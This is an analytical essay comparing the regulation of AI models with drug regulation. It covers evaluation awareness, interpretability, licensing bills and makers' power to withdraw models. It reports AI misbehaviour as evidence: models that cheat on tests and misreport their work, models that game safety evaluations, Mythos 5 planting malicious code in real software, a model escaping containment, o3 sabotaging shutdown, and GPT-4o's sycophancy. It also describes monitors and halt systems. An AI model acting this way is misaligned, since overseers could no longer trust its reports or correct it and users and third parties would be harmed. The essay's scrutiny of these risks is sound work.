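Lithium tablets contain the same salt as they did fifty years ago. Copies of an AI model vary even less than batches of a drug, because they all have identical weights, but companies replace their models quickly. Outside testers published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 in November. A one-year trial of Mythos 5 that began in June would now be half finished, and the model would already be two versions out of date.

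Testers may also examine a slightly different model from the one customers get. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it, an arrangement that would seem odd in a drug review.

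Even a single version can become several products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes one model in two forms. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser filters, so a test of one form doesn't show how safe the other is. Businesses then add their own instructions and connect the model to their files and tools.

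Drug regulators have some experience with products that change. The FDA's draft on gene editing would let a developer swap one guide molecule for another within limits set in advance. But the developer knows what the guide does and which part of the treatment has changed. Further training can alter any of an AI model's weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours changed.

### Uses that nobody has listed

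The FDA approves a drug only for a particular indication, but AI companies tend to publish a list of forbidden uses and leave customers to find the permitted ones.

Doctors are also allowed to prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. David Radley and colleagues (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were for such uses, mostly with little or no scientific support. Still, a doctor chose each of those uses for a particular patient, and the drug had passed trials for at least one purpose. People usually consult a chatbot without a professional involved.

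The absence of a stated use also makes it hard to add up benefits and risks. A patient who takes a drug normally bears its side effects and can agree to them beforehand. With a general-purpose model, one person may get the benefit while a stranger suffers the harm, and the user can't consent to that risk on the stranger's behalf. For example, Anthropic judged that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

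The company deals with this mainly through its filters, which involve the same trade-off that regulators face. A stricter filter blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted blocking more harmless cybersecurity requests because the model had become better at cybersecurity. Regulators could also assess each risky use separately, much as the FDA proposes to rate each function of a generative medical device. But they would be assessing only the dangers they could foresee, and a general-purpose model can also be dangerous in other ways.

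### What should testers measure?

Testers can count some kinds of bad AI behaviour without understanding how the models work, almost as easily as researchers in a cancer trial can count deaths. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether five leading models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

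The limit of what a model can do is harder to find than the harmful dose of a drug, which toxicologists can find by raising the dose in animals until they see harm. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model failed some but did well enough that the tasks could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. It still concluded, partly from trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.2 it relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. These are reasonable expert judgements, but they don't have a margin of error as a trial result does.

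Most test scores are also surrogate endpoints, since people care about what a model does for its users and to everyone else, not how it scores. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum writer peralice, describes an informal experiment in which a surrogate seemed to improve without the outcome improving. The writer did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It used "honeypots", artificial tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of attempts across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in an ordinary programming task, and the writer's impression was that it misreported its work and took advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. Flecainide similarly improved patients' heart recordings while putting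 those patients in danger.

Measurements of an AI model's behavior can also go wrong because the model, unlike a drug, can give a misleading account of its own work. When the writer skimmed the cases that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account made the grader look mistaken. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had described its solution with figures slightly different from those in its code.

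Nobody wants to wait to count the victims of the worst outcomes, such as an engineered epidemic, so testers have to measure a model's dangerous abilities and infer the harm from them. This can justify caution before anyone gets hurt, but the inference rests partly on guesses about how many people would try to misuse the model and whether anything else would stop them.

### Compared with what?

Researchers can run randomised trials of general-purpose AI for particular tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers work on 246 programming tasks, and decided at random whether AI was allowed on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about programming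 now. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason not to rely on users' satisfaction in place of a comparison group, just as doctors' confidence in a useless drug was no substitute for a trial.

Trials can also study dangerous uses if researchers choose safe stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core steps, so the models gave no clear advantage, though the first group did somewhat better on several tasks. Companies had replaced the tested models by the time the results appeared.

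For effects on society as a whole, there may be no proper control group. A randomised trial works only if the treatment doesn't affect the untreated group. One patient's lithium doesn't affect another patient's mood, but one firm's use of AI can affect its competitors. Suppose researchers give an AI system to 50 of 100 competing firms. Each of the 50 wins customers from its rivals and hires 10 people, and each of the other 50 loses 10 workers. The trial shows a difference of 20 jobs per firm, although total employment hasn't changed. If all 100 firms then adopt the system, none gains an advantage over the others, and the apparent gain of 20 jobs per firm doesn't occur.

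The same problem affects security. If a model helps criminals write malicious software, the software can harm people who never used the model, including those in the control group. A trial could find no difference between the groups while both became worse off. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by assigning whole towns or regions to a treatment, but an AI model on the internet is available in every town at once.

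### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that recent models often consider that they may be under evaluation, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This doesn't require consciousness. A model that has learned from a vast amount of text may pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and those signs can influence what it does.

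Several reports suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated safety audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Those figures come from another forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the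 model's behaviour.

Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached. Volkswagen's engineers had written the instructions deliberately, and investigators could find them in the software. Training can also lead an AI model to behave differently during tests, but this can happen without anyone intending it, and no line of code reveals it.

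Patients react to trials as well. They may eat better or report fewer symptoms because a researcher is paying attention to them. A randomised trial can cope with this because both groups know they are in a trial. If the attention improves everyone's result by *h* and the drug adds *β*, the difference between the groups is

(*β* + *h*) − *h* = *β*

A safety test of an AI model usually has no comparison group whose result testers can subtract. If the model misbehaves at a rate *r* in ordinary use and the test changes that rate by *h*, the testers see only the sum *r* + *h* and can't separate the two.

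Comparing two models on the same test helps only if both react to the test equally. In one experiment, peralice added a line to the start of a honeypot task stating that the benchmark measured how agents behave. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. The newer model's advantage was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it, so half of the apparent improvement in the test with the line came from the newer model's stronger reaction to it.

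A model's reaction to being tested can also make it look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which a model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for instance, treat a warning as one more obstacle to get past. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line stated what the benchmark measured.

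Safety tests remain useful when models can recognise them, but a pass becomes weaker evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. Then 855 safe models and 20 dangerous ones pass, so about 2% of the models that passed are dangerous. Now suppose the dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. Then 84 of them pass, and about 9% of the models that passed are dangerous, only slightly below the 10% before testing. About 26% of the models that fail are dangerous, so a failure is still evidence of danger.

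Running the same test more often doesn't fix this, because the rule of three assumes that the observed cases resemble the cases that matter. A million well-behaved answers to obvious tests therefore don't establish an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in situations that don't look like tests.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had to consider whether the model's apparent belief that nothing was real excused this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real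 people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. That seems wise, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever the reason.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic, but they can't give a model the equivalent of a placebo. They can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal signals that seemed to represent test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some of its safety tests. In some of them the model misbehaved more than before. The researchers couldn't explain the whole model, but they made good use of partial knowledge of its mechanism by finding and weakening one step that was distorting their results.

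### How near is an explanation?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people are right to be alarmed that nobody understands how AI systems work, and he described a race between interpretability and the growing power of the models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also hoped that researchers would be able to examine a model much as doctors scan a brain, and he expected this within five to ten years.

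The main method at the time broke a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular bridge or the idea of hedging. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's answers change, and trace how some features trigger others as the model produces an answer. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In pharmacological terms, researchers had identified many possible targets and a few short pathways.

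Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". By December 2026 it had shifted its focus to safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitoring systems based on such tools, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

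Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Two leading groups in the field have therefore moved away from seeking the complete explanation that a strict rule of waiting would require.

One reason for the change is that an easier source of information, the reasoning many models write out before they answer, is becoming less useful to monitors. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These newer models are more capable, but people can observe less of how they reach an answer.

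Amodei's target has not failed, since it concerned detecting problems and 2027 has not begun. Lindsey's priorities may help meet it. A tool that reliably revealed deception could make AI safer, as blood tests made lithium safer. If a rule made companies wait for such a tool, the wait would plausibly end, but a wait for a full explanation might not, particularly if each new model needed a new explanation.

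That doesn't automatically make the stricter rule wrong. The earlier model of waiting shows why. Suppose a new AI system would save 100,000 lives a year if safe, and that a year of research has only a 5% chance of revealing whether it is dangerous. If the danger is human extinction, about 8 billion deaths, then waiting a year is better whenever the chance of that outcome is above *p*, where

(1 − *p*) × 100,000 = 0.05 × *p* × 8,000,000,000

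This gives a *p* of about 1 in 4,000. Clearly, someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 should wait and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should release, but no trial can settle which estimate is right. The calculation also assumes that every company waits. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system that year, one company's delay withholds the benefits of its own system without preventing any harm.

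### Withhold, license or release?

People who think the chance of catastrophe is high usually want to stop the most powerful systems before anyone builds them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, signed the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to ban superintelligence, though senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

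The statement doesn't ask for a complete account of how a system works. Scientists could in principle agree that a system is safe without one, as they did with anaesthetics. The statement also doesn't seek to ban existing chatbots. Its signatories can accept aspirin as a precedent for releasing today's models and still reject it for a system that people might be unable to withdraw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest argument for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards good behaviour in the situations that arise during it, but the system's resulting goals may produce quite different behaviour elsewhere. In their view, companies can correct mistakes while a system is too weak to resist, but the decisive test comes when it is strong enough to take control, and humanity wouldn't survive a failure. Every earlier test happens under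 safer conditions. They conclude that governments should agree to halt the development of such systems worldwide.

The reasoning identifies a real gap in the evidence, which evaluation awareness widens, but it gives much weaker support to the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain. Uncertainty about a system's goals doesn't show that they will be deadly, and companies may learn something useful from less powerful systems that fail in similar ways. A worldwide halt would also need enforcement in countries that distrust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would be very hard but think the alternative is worse.

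Others would let companies release models that pass tests. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could require approval for some algorithms before sale. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told a Senate committee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread use. One argument for requiring approval is that AI companies may otherwise never look for inconvenient results. Drug makers run expensive trials because they can't sell their drugs without them.

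In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a longtime scholar of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. They doubt that it would suit the most advanced AI if governments copied it unchanged. The regulated product is hard to define, and several companies may train, adapt and distribute it. The harms are more deeply uncertain than a drug's side effects, because nobody can list them all or give them sensible probabilities. They may also spread from one person or system to another, whereas a drug's side effects usually stop with the patient.

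Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, and they don't reject licensing altogether. The FDA took decades to develop its own standards. But an AI regulator set up now would have to rely on tests that some models can distinguish from ordinary use, and a licence might give the public more confidence than those tests justify.

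In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put more weight on society than on the model. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. The check works regardless of which AI model helped the customer and whether anyone understands that model.

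Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model alone. A model that writes a polite email asking for a payment usually has no way to distinguish a company from a fraudster, so no test of the model can make it safe against fraud, but better checks on payments might stop the fraud. The argument is strong for misuse, where the harm has to pass through other institutions that can stop it. It is weaker when a model itself takes harmful actions that nobody requested, as Mythos 5 did, or when new defences take years to build and new models take months. Resilience is also compatible with licensing, and it would be just as useful under a ban, since bans can fail.

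### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A company doesn't need approval to release a model, but it must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The law assumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of such a model must also notify the Commission, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. After release, the Commission can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

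None of these duties requires companies to explain how the model works. The closest is in an annex on documentation, where companies must describe what the model is designed to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Parameters are mostly the weights. No company could explain what each weight in a large model contributes, so "as applicable" presumably limits the requirement. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, require enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output, which is closer to what a drug label provides than to an account of the drug's mechanism of action.

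An official code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, addresses one weakness of testing, which is that a model may deceive its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. Under the code, makers of the riskiest models should reduce the chance of this, but the code can't give them a method that works.

In the United States, members of Congress had proposed three major bills by early December 2026, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently:

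| Law or bill | What a company needs before release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval, but the company must assess and reduce systemic risks | Mainly the company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |

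Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This would give strangers some protection, which a patient's consent can't do. The bill's main weakness is that, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, most other measures would start only after 18 months. A company that replaced its models as quickly as Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 could release about seven versions in that time.

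None of the requirements Hashim and colleagues describe would make a developer explain how its model works. A regulator that sets safety standards could perhaps add that requirement later, but the bills, like drug law, rely mostly on tests. MONITOR is closest to the FDA's system because a company would need permission before release. Hashim and colleagues think it would put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The White House's AI task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

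When tests are inconclusive, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The FDA can refuse a drug merely because the evidence is too thin. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put much more of the burden on the government, which could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

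Frances Kelsey could not have met that standard for thalidomide in 1961. An official who suspects an AI model may have even less evidence than she did, such as a few odd transcripts from a model that behaves well whenever someone appears to be checking.

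## Does the maker's continuing control change the comparison?

When Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application for thalidomide in March 1962, more than 1,000 American doctors already had supplies of it, and that summer FDA inspectors went from doctor to doctor trying to track down the tablets. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers wouldn't need inspectors to withdraw it, because the company can see what people do with the model, restrict it, replace it overnight or turn it off. If a maker keeps that much control after release, perhaps it can safely release something it understands less well than a drug.

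### Four powers

| Power | Drug maker | Provider of a hosted model | Publisher of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch its use | Gets reports of side effects from doctors and patients | Can record requests and answers, within the limits of its privacy promises | Can count downloads and read what users choose to publish |
| Restrict it | Can limit distribution, but doctors choose the patients | Can block topics, ban users and reserve some abilities for vetted customers | Can set licence terms and train the model to refuse, but users can undo the training |
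| Change it | Can revise the label, but a new formula needs approval and old tablets stay as they were | Can replace the model for everyone within hours | Can publish a new version but can't make anyone use it |
| Stop it | Can recall tablets that nobody has taken yet | Can switch the model off | Can take down its own copy |

A drug maker has more control when a regulator requires it. Under thalidomide's restricted return, pharmacists dispensed no more than 28 days' supply, so its maker, Celgene, could have cut off any patient within a month. But nobody can recall a dose once a patient has swallowed it. The body usually clears a drug within hours or days, although leflunomide, an arthritis drug that can harm a fetus, may take up to two years to disappear. Doctors can speed its removal in a woman who wants to become pregnant by giving her a powder that binds the drug in her gut.

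A downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone has a copy. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly, and although Meta asked websites to remove copies, people kept sharing them. Restrictions trained into a model aren't much more durable than limits on who can download it. Later that year, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had published with extensive safety training, so that it almost never refused harmful requests.

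Users can benefit when a maker gives up control. A hospital that downloads a model can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes. If it rents a hosted model instead, the provider may change or retire it, leaving the hospital with test results for a version it can no longer use. Outside researchers can also study the internals of an open-weight model without asking the publisher.

Even the provider of a hosted model cannot control what the model has already produced. Switching off a model that wrote faulty code does not stop the code from running in other people's programs. The provider also loses control of the model itself if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then run or publish it.

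### Can control replace understanding?

People want to know how a technology works largely to predict when it will fail and what else it will do. A maker that can spot trouble early and reverse it has less need to predict it. Psychiatrists use lithium this way, measuring its level in the blood and adjusting the dose accordingly.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the best-known argument for this approach in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was leaded petrol. Oil companies had built refineries and car makers had designed engines around it, so governments that wanted to remove the lead faced high costs.

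Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and advised people to prefer choices they could correct later. He considered a choice easy to correct if a mistake would be quick and cheap to detect, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. People can choose this way without fully understanding the technology. By these standards, a hosted chatbot looks much easier to correct than a nuclear power station, which can take a decade to build and longer to dismantle.

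The earlier model of waiting can put a rough value on such control. With the same numbers as before, waiting three years for an explanation that is certain to come (*u* = 1) costs 270 lives on average. Releasing now costs 0.1 × (500 × *D* + *I*), where *D* is the number of years before somebody withdraws a harmful technology and *I* is the number of later deaths that withdrawal can't prevent. Suppose the maker can cut *D* from two years to 0.1, or about five weeks:

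| Deaths that withdrawal can't prevent (*I*) | Cost of waiting | Cost of release, *D* = 2 | Cost of release, *D* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 100 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 270 | 300 | 205 |
| 3,000 | 270 | 400 | 305 |

With 2,000 lasting deaths, the faster withdrawal makes releasing the technology better than waiting. With 3,000, waiting is still better, and would be even if the maker could withdraw the technology instantly, because releasing it would still lose 300 lives.

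*D* includes the time it takes to notice the harm, so an off switch doesn't make *D* small on its own. Merck could stop selling Vioxx almost as soon as it decided to, but by then the drug had been on sale for five years. Suppose that, in the example with 2,000 lasting deaths, it takes 23 months to notice the harm and one more for the maker to withdraw the technology. An instant off switch would then reduce the expected deaths from release only from 300 to about 296.

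Control can also prevent more harm than the table shows, because the model treats *I* as fixed, which fits damage that happens all at once. If the 2,000 lasting deaths instead build up evenly over two years of use, withdrawal after five weeks prevents all but 100 of them, and the average loss from release is only 15 lives. A maker's control therefore helps most when harm builds up gradually and shows early, and very little when the harm is complete before anyone notices it.

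### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on most of the company's own tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in effect a small randomised trial in which some users got the new version and others the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the good results, and it released the update.

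The trial missed the problem because it measured the wrong outcome. A thumbs-up is a surrogate endpoint for an answer that is good for the user, and users can give one to flattery that doesn't help them. Their ratings had also helped to train the update. OpenAI thinks that this new training signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The model of waiting discussed earlier supports a small first release, but such a release reveals a harm only if somebody measures it.

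OpenAI's control over the model worked well after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update reached everyone, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did all this before it fully knew why the update had gone wrong. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked that nobody can roll back an open-source model in this way.

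The flattery was unusually easy to catch because people could see it in their own conversations and complained at once. If the update had made the model slightly worse at recognising when a user was in danger, OpenAI might not have noticed for months. The rollback also didn't help people who had already followed bad advice. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something they couldn't undo, that would have been 5,000 people.

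Withdrawing the whole model turned out to be harder than withdrawing one update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI could technically have switched the model off at any moment, but people had come to depend on it within only about 15 months of its release, as Collingridge would have expected.

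### How quickly can a company stop its own model?

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had to stop a research model that had gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to abandon that model's training run and start a new one.

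OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. It had judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause of any development over safety concerns.

OpenAI has since described a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that a job has to keep requesting computation from the model, and the system refuses any request from a job that someone has marked for stopping. If the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it refuses every request. It covers only research because, OpenAI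 says, its public services have their own means of taking a model down.

If the new system had worked as described on 20 September, and the person who saw the alert had immediately ordered a halt, the model would have stopped in less than 19 minutes. Noticing and confirming the problem would have taken almost all of that time, so an even faster switch would hardly have helped. OpenAI now aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

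OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then by the public, as it set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think a model's training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once the public has the model, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour, on filters and on investigating misuse afterwards, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company therefore has the tightest control when the fewest people are using the model, which is hard to avoid because a model can't do much for people while it is sealed off from them.

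OpenAI itself doesn't treat a fast halt as sufficient. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

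### Every update makes the evidence older

A company that changes its product to fix one problem may create another, which its earlier tests can't reveal.

The FDA handles planned changes to medical devices that use AI through predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, the makers of the retina model might plan to retrain it on photographs from new cameras, and promise to release the new version only if it still detects 87% of serious cases in a fresh set of patients. They couldn't use the same plan to start diagnosing glaucoma.

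Bad updates can pass a plan's tests by chance. If a company proposes 20 updates that each make its device worse, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Small losses can also add up. If a company may release any version that is no more than one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could make the device ten points less accurate. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) used simulations to study this gradual decline, which statisticians call bio-creep. They found that some reasonable-looking approval policies allowed it, but a regulator could largely prevent it by limiting the error rate over the whole series of updates.

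It's much harder to write such a plan for a general-purpose model. The developer would have to say which behaviours an update may change and which must stay the same, but retraining a model to be more helpful with programming might also alter how it talks to someone who is depressed. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update fairly subtle.

An update can also spread a fault widely before its maker can withdraw it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's software tried to read 21 values for a new attack-detection rule when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The company couldn't repair most of the machines remotely,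 because a computer that crashes as it starts can't download a fix. Technicians had to go from machine to machine, and some organisations needed more than a week to recover.

In the model's terms, *D* was 78 minutes, and most of the damage came afterwards. The mechanism was not mysterious, since people had written the code, and engineers found the fault quickly once they looked. Even without understanding the fault, CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by first sending the update to 1% of those computers, which would have disabled about 85,000. The company has since introduced staged releases. These work well for crashes, which are immediate and obvious, but less well for faults that users enjoy, as GPT-4o's A/B test showed.

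### What if the system resists correction?

Unlike a drug, an AI system that can plan and use tools might interfere with attempts to stop it, since it can't finish most tasks once it is switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

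o3 had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show that it wanted to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the sabotage disappeared when they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority. Those models are also old by now. But a maker that relies on a stop button needs the system to accept a shutdown even when its instructions are badly written.

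A system could have a good reason to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a robot that is unsure whether its plan would please the person it works for. The robot does better on average by letting the person stop a bad plan than by acting on its own. The argument fails if the robot is certain that it is right, or if it thinks the person often stops good plans. Nobody knows how to guarantee through training that a language model will have the right kind of uncertainty.

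A halt system like OpenAI's doesn't need the model's cooperation, because it works by denying the model computing power. But somebody still has to notice the problem, and the system can't stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes such risks into account by sometimes covering even models that the company uses only internally, because they might get around human oversight.

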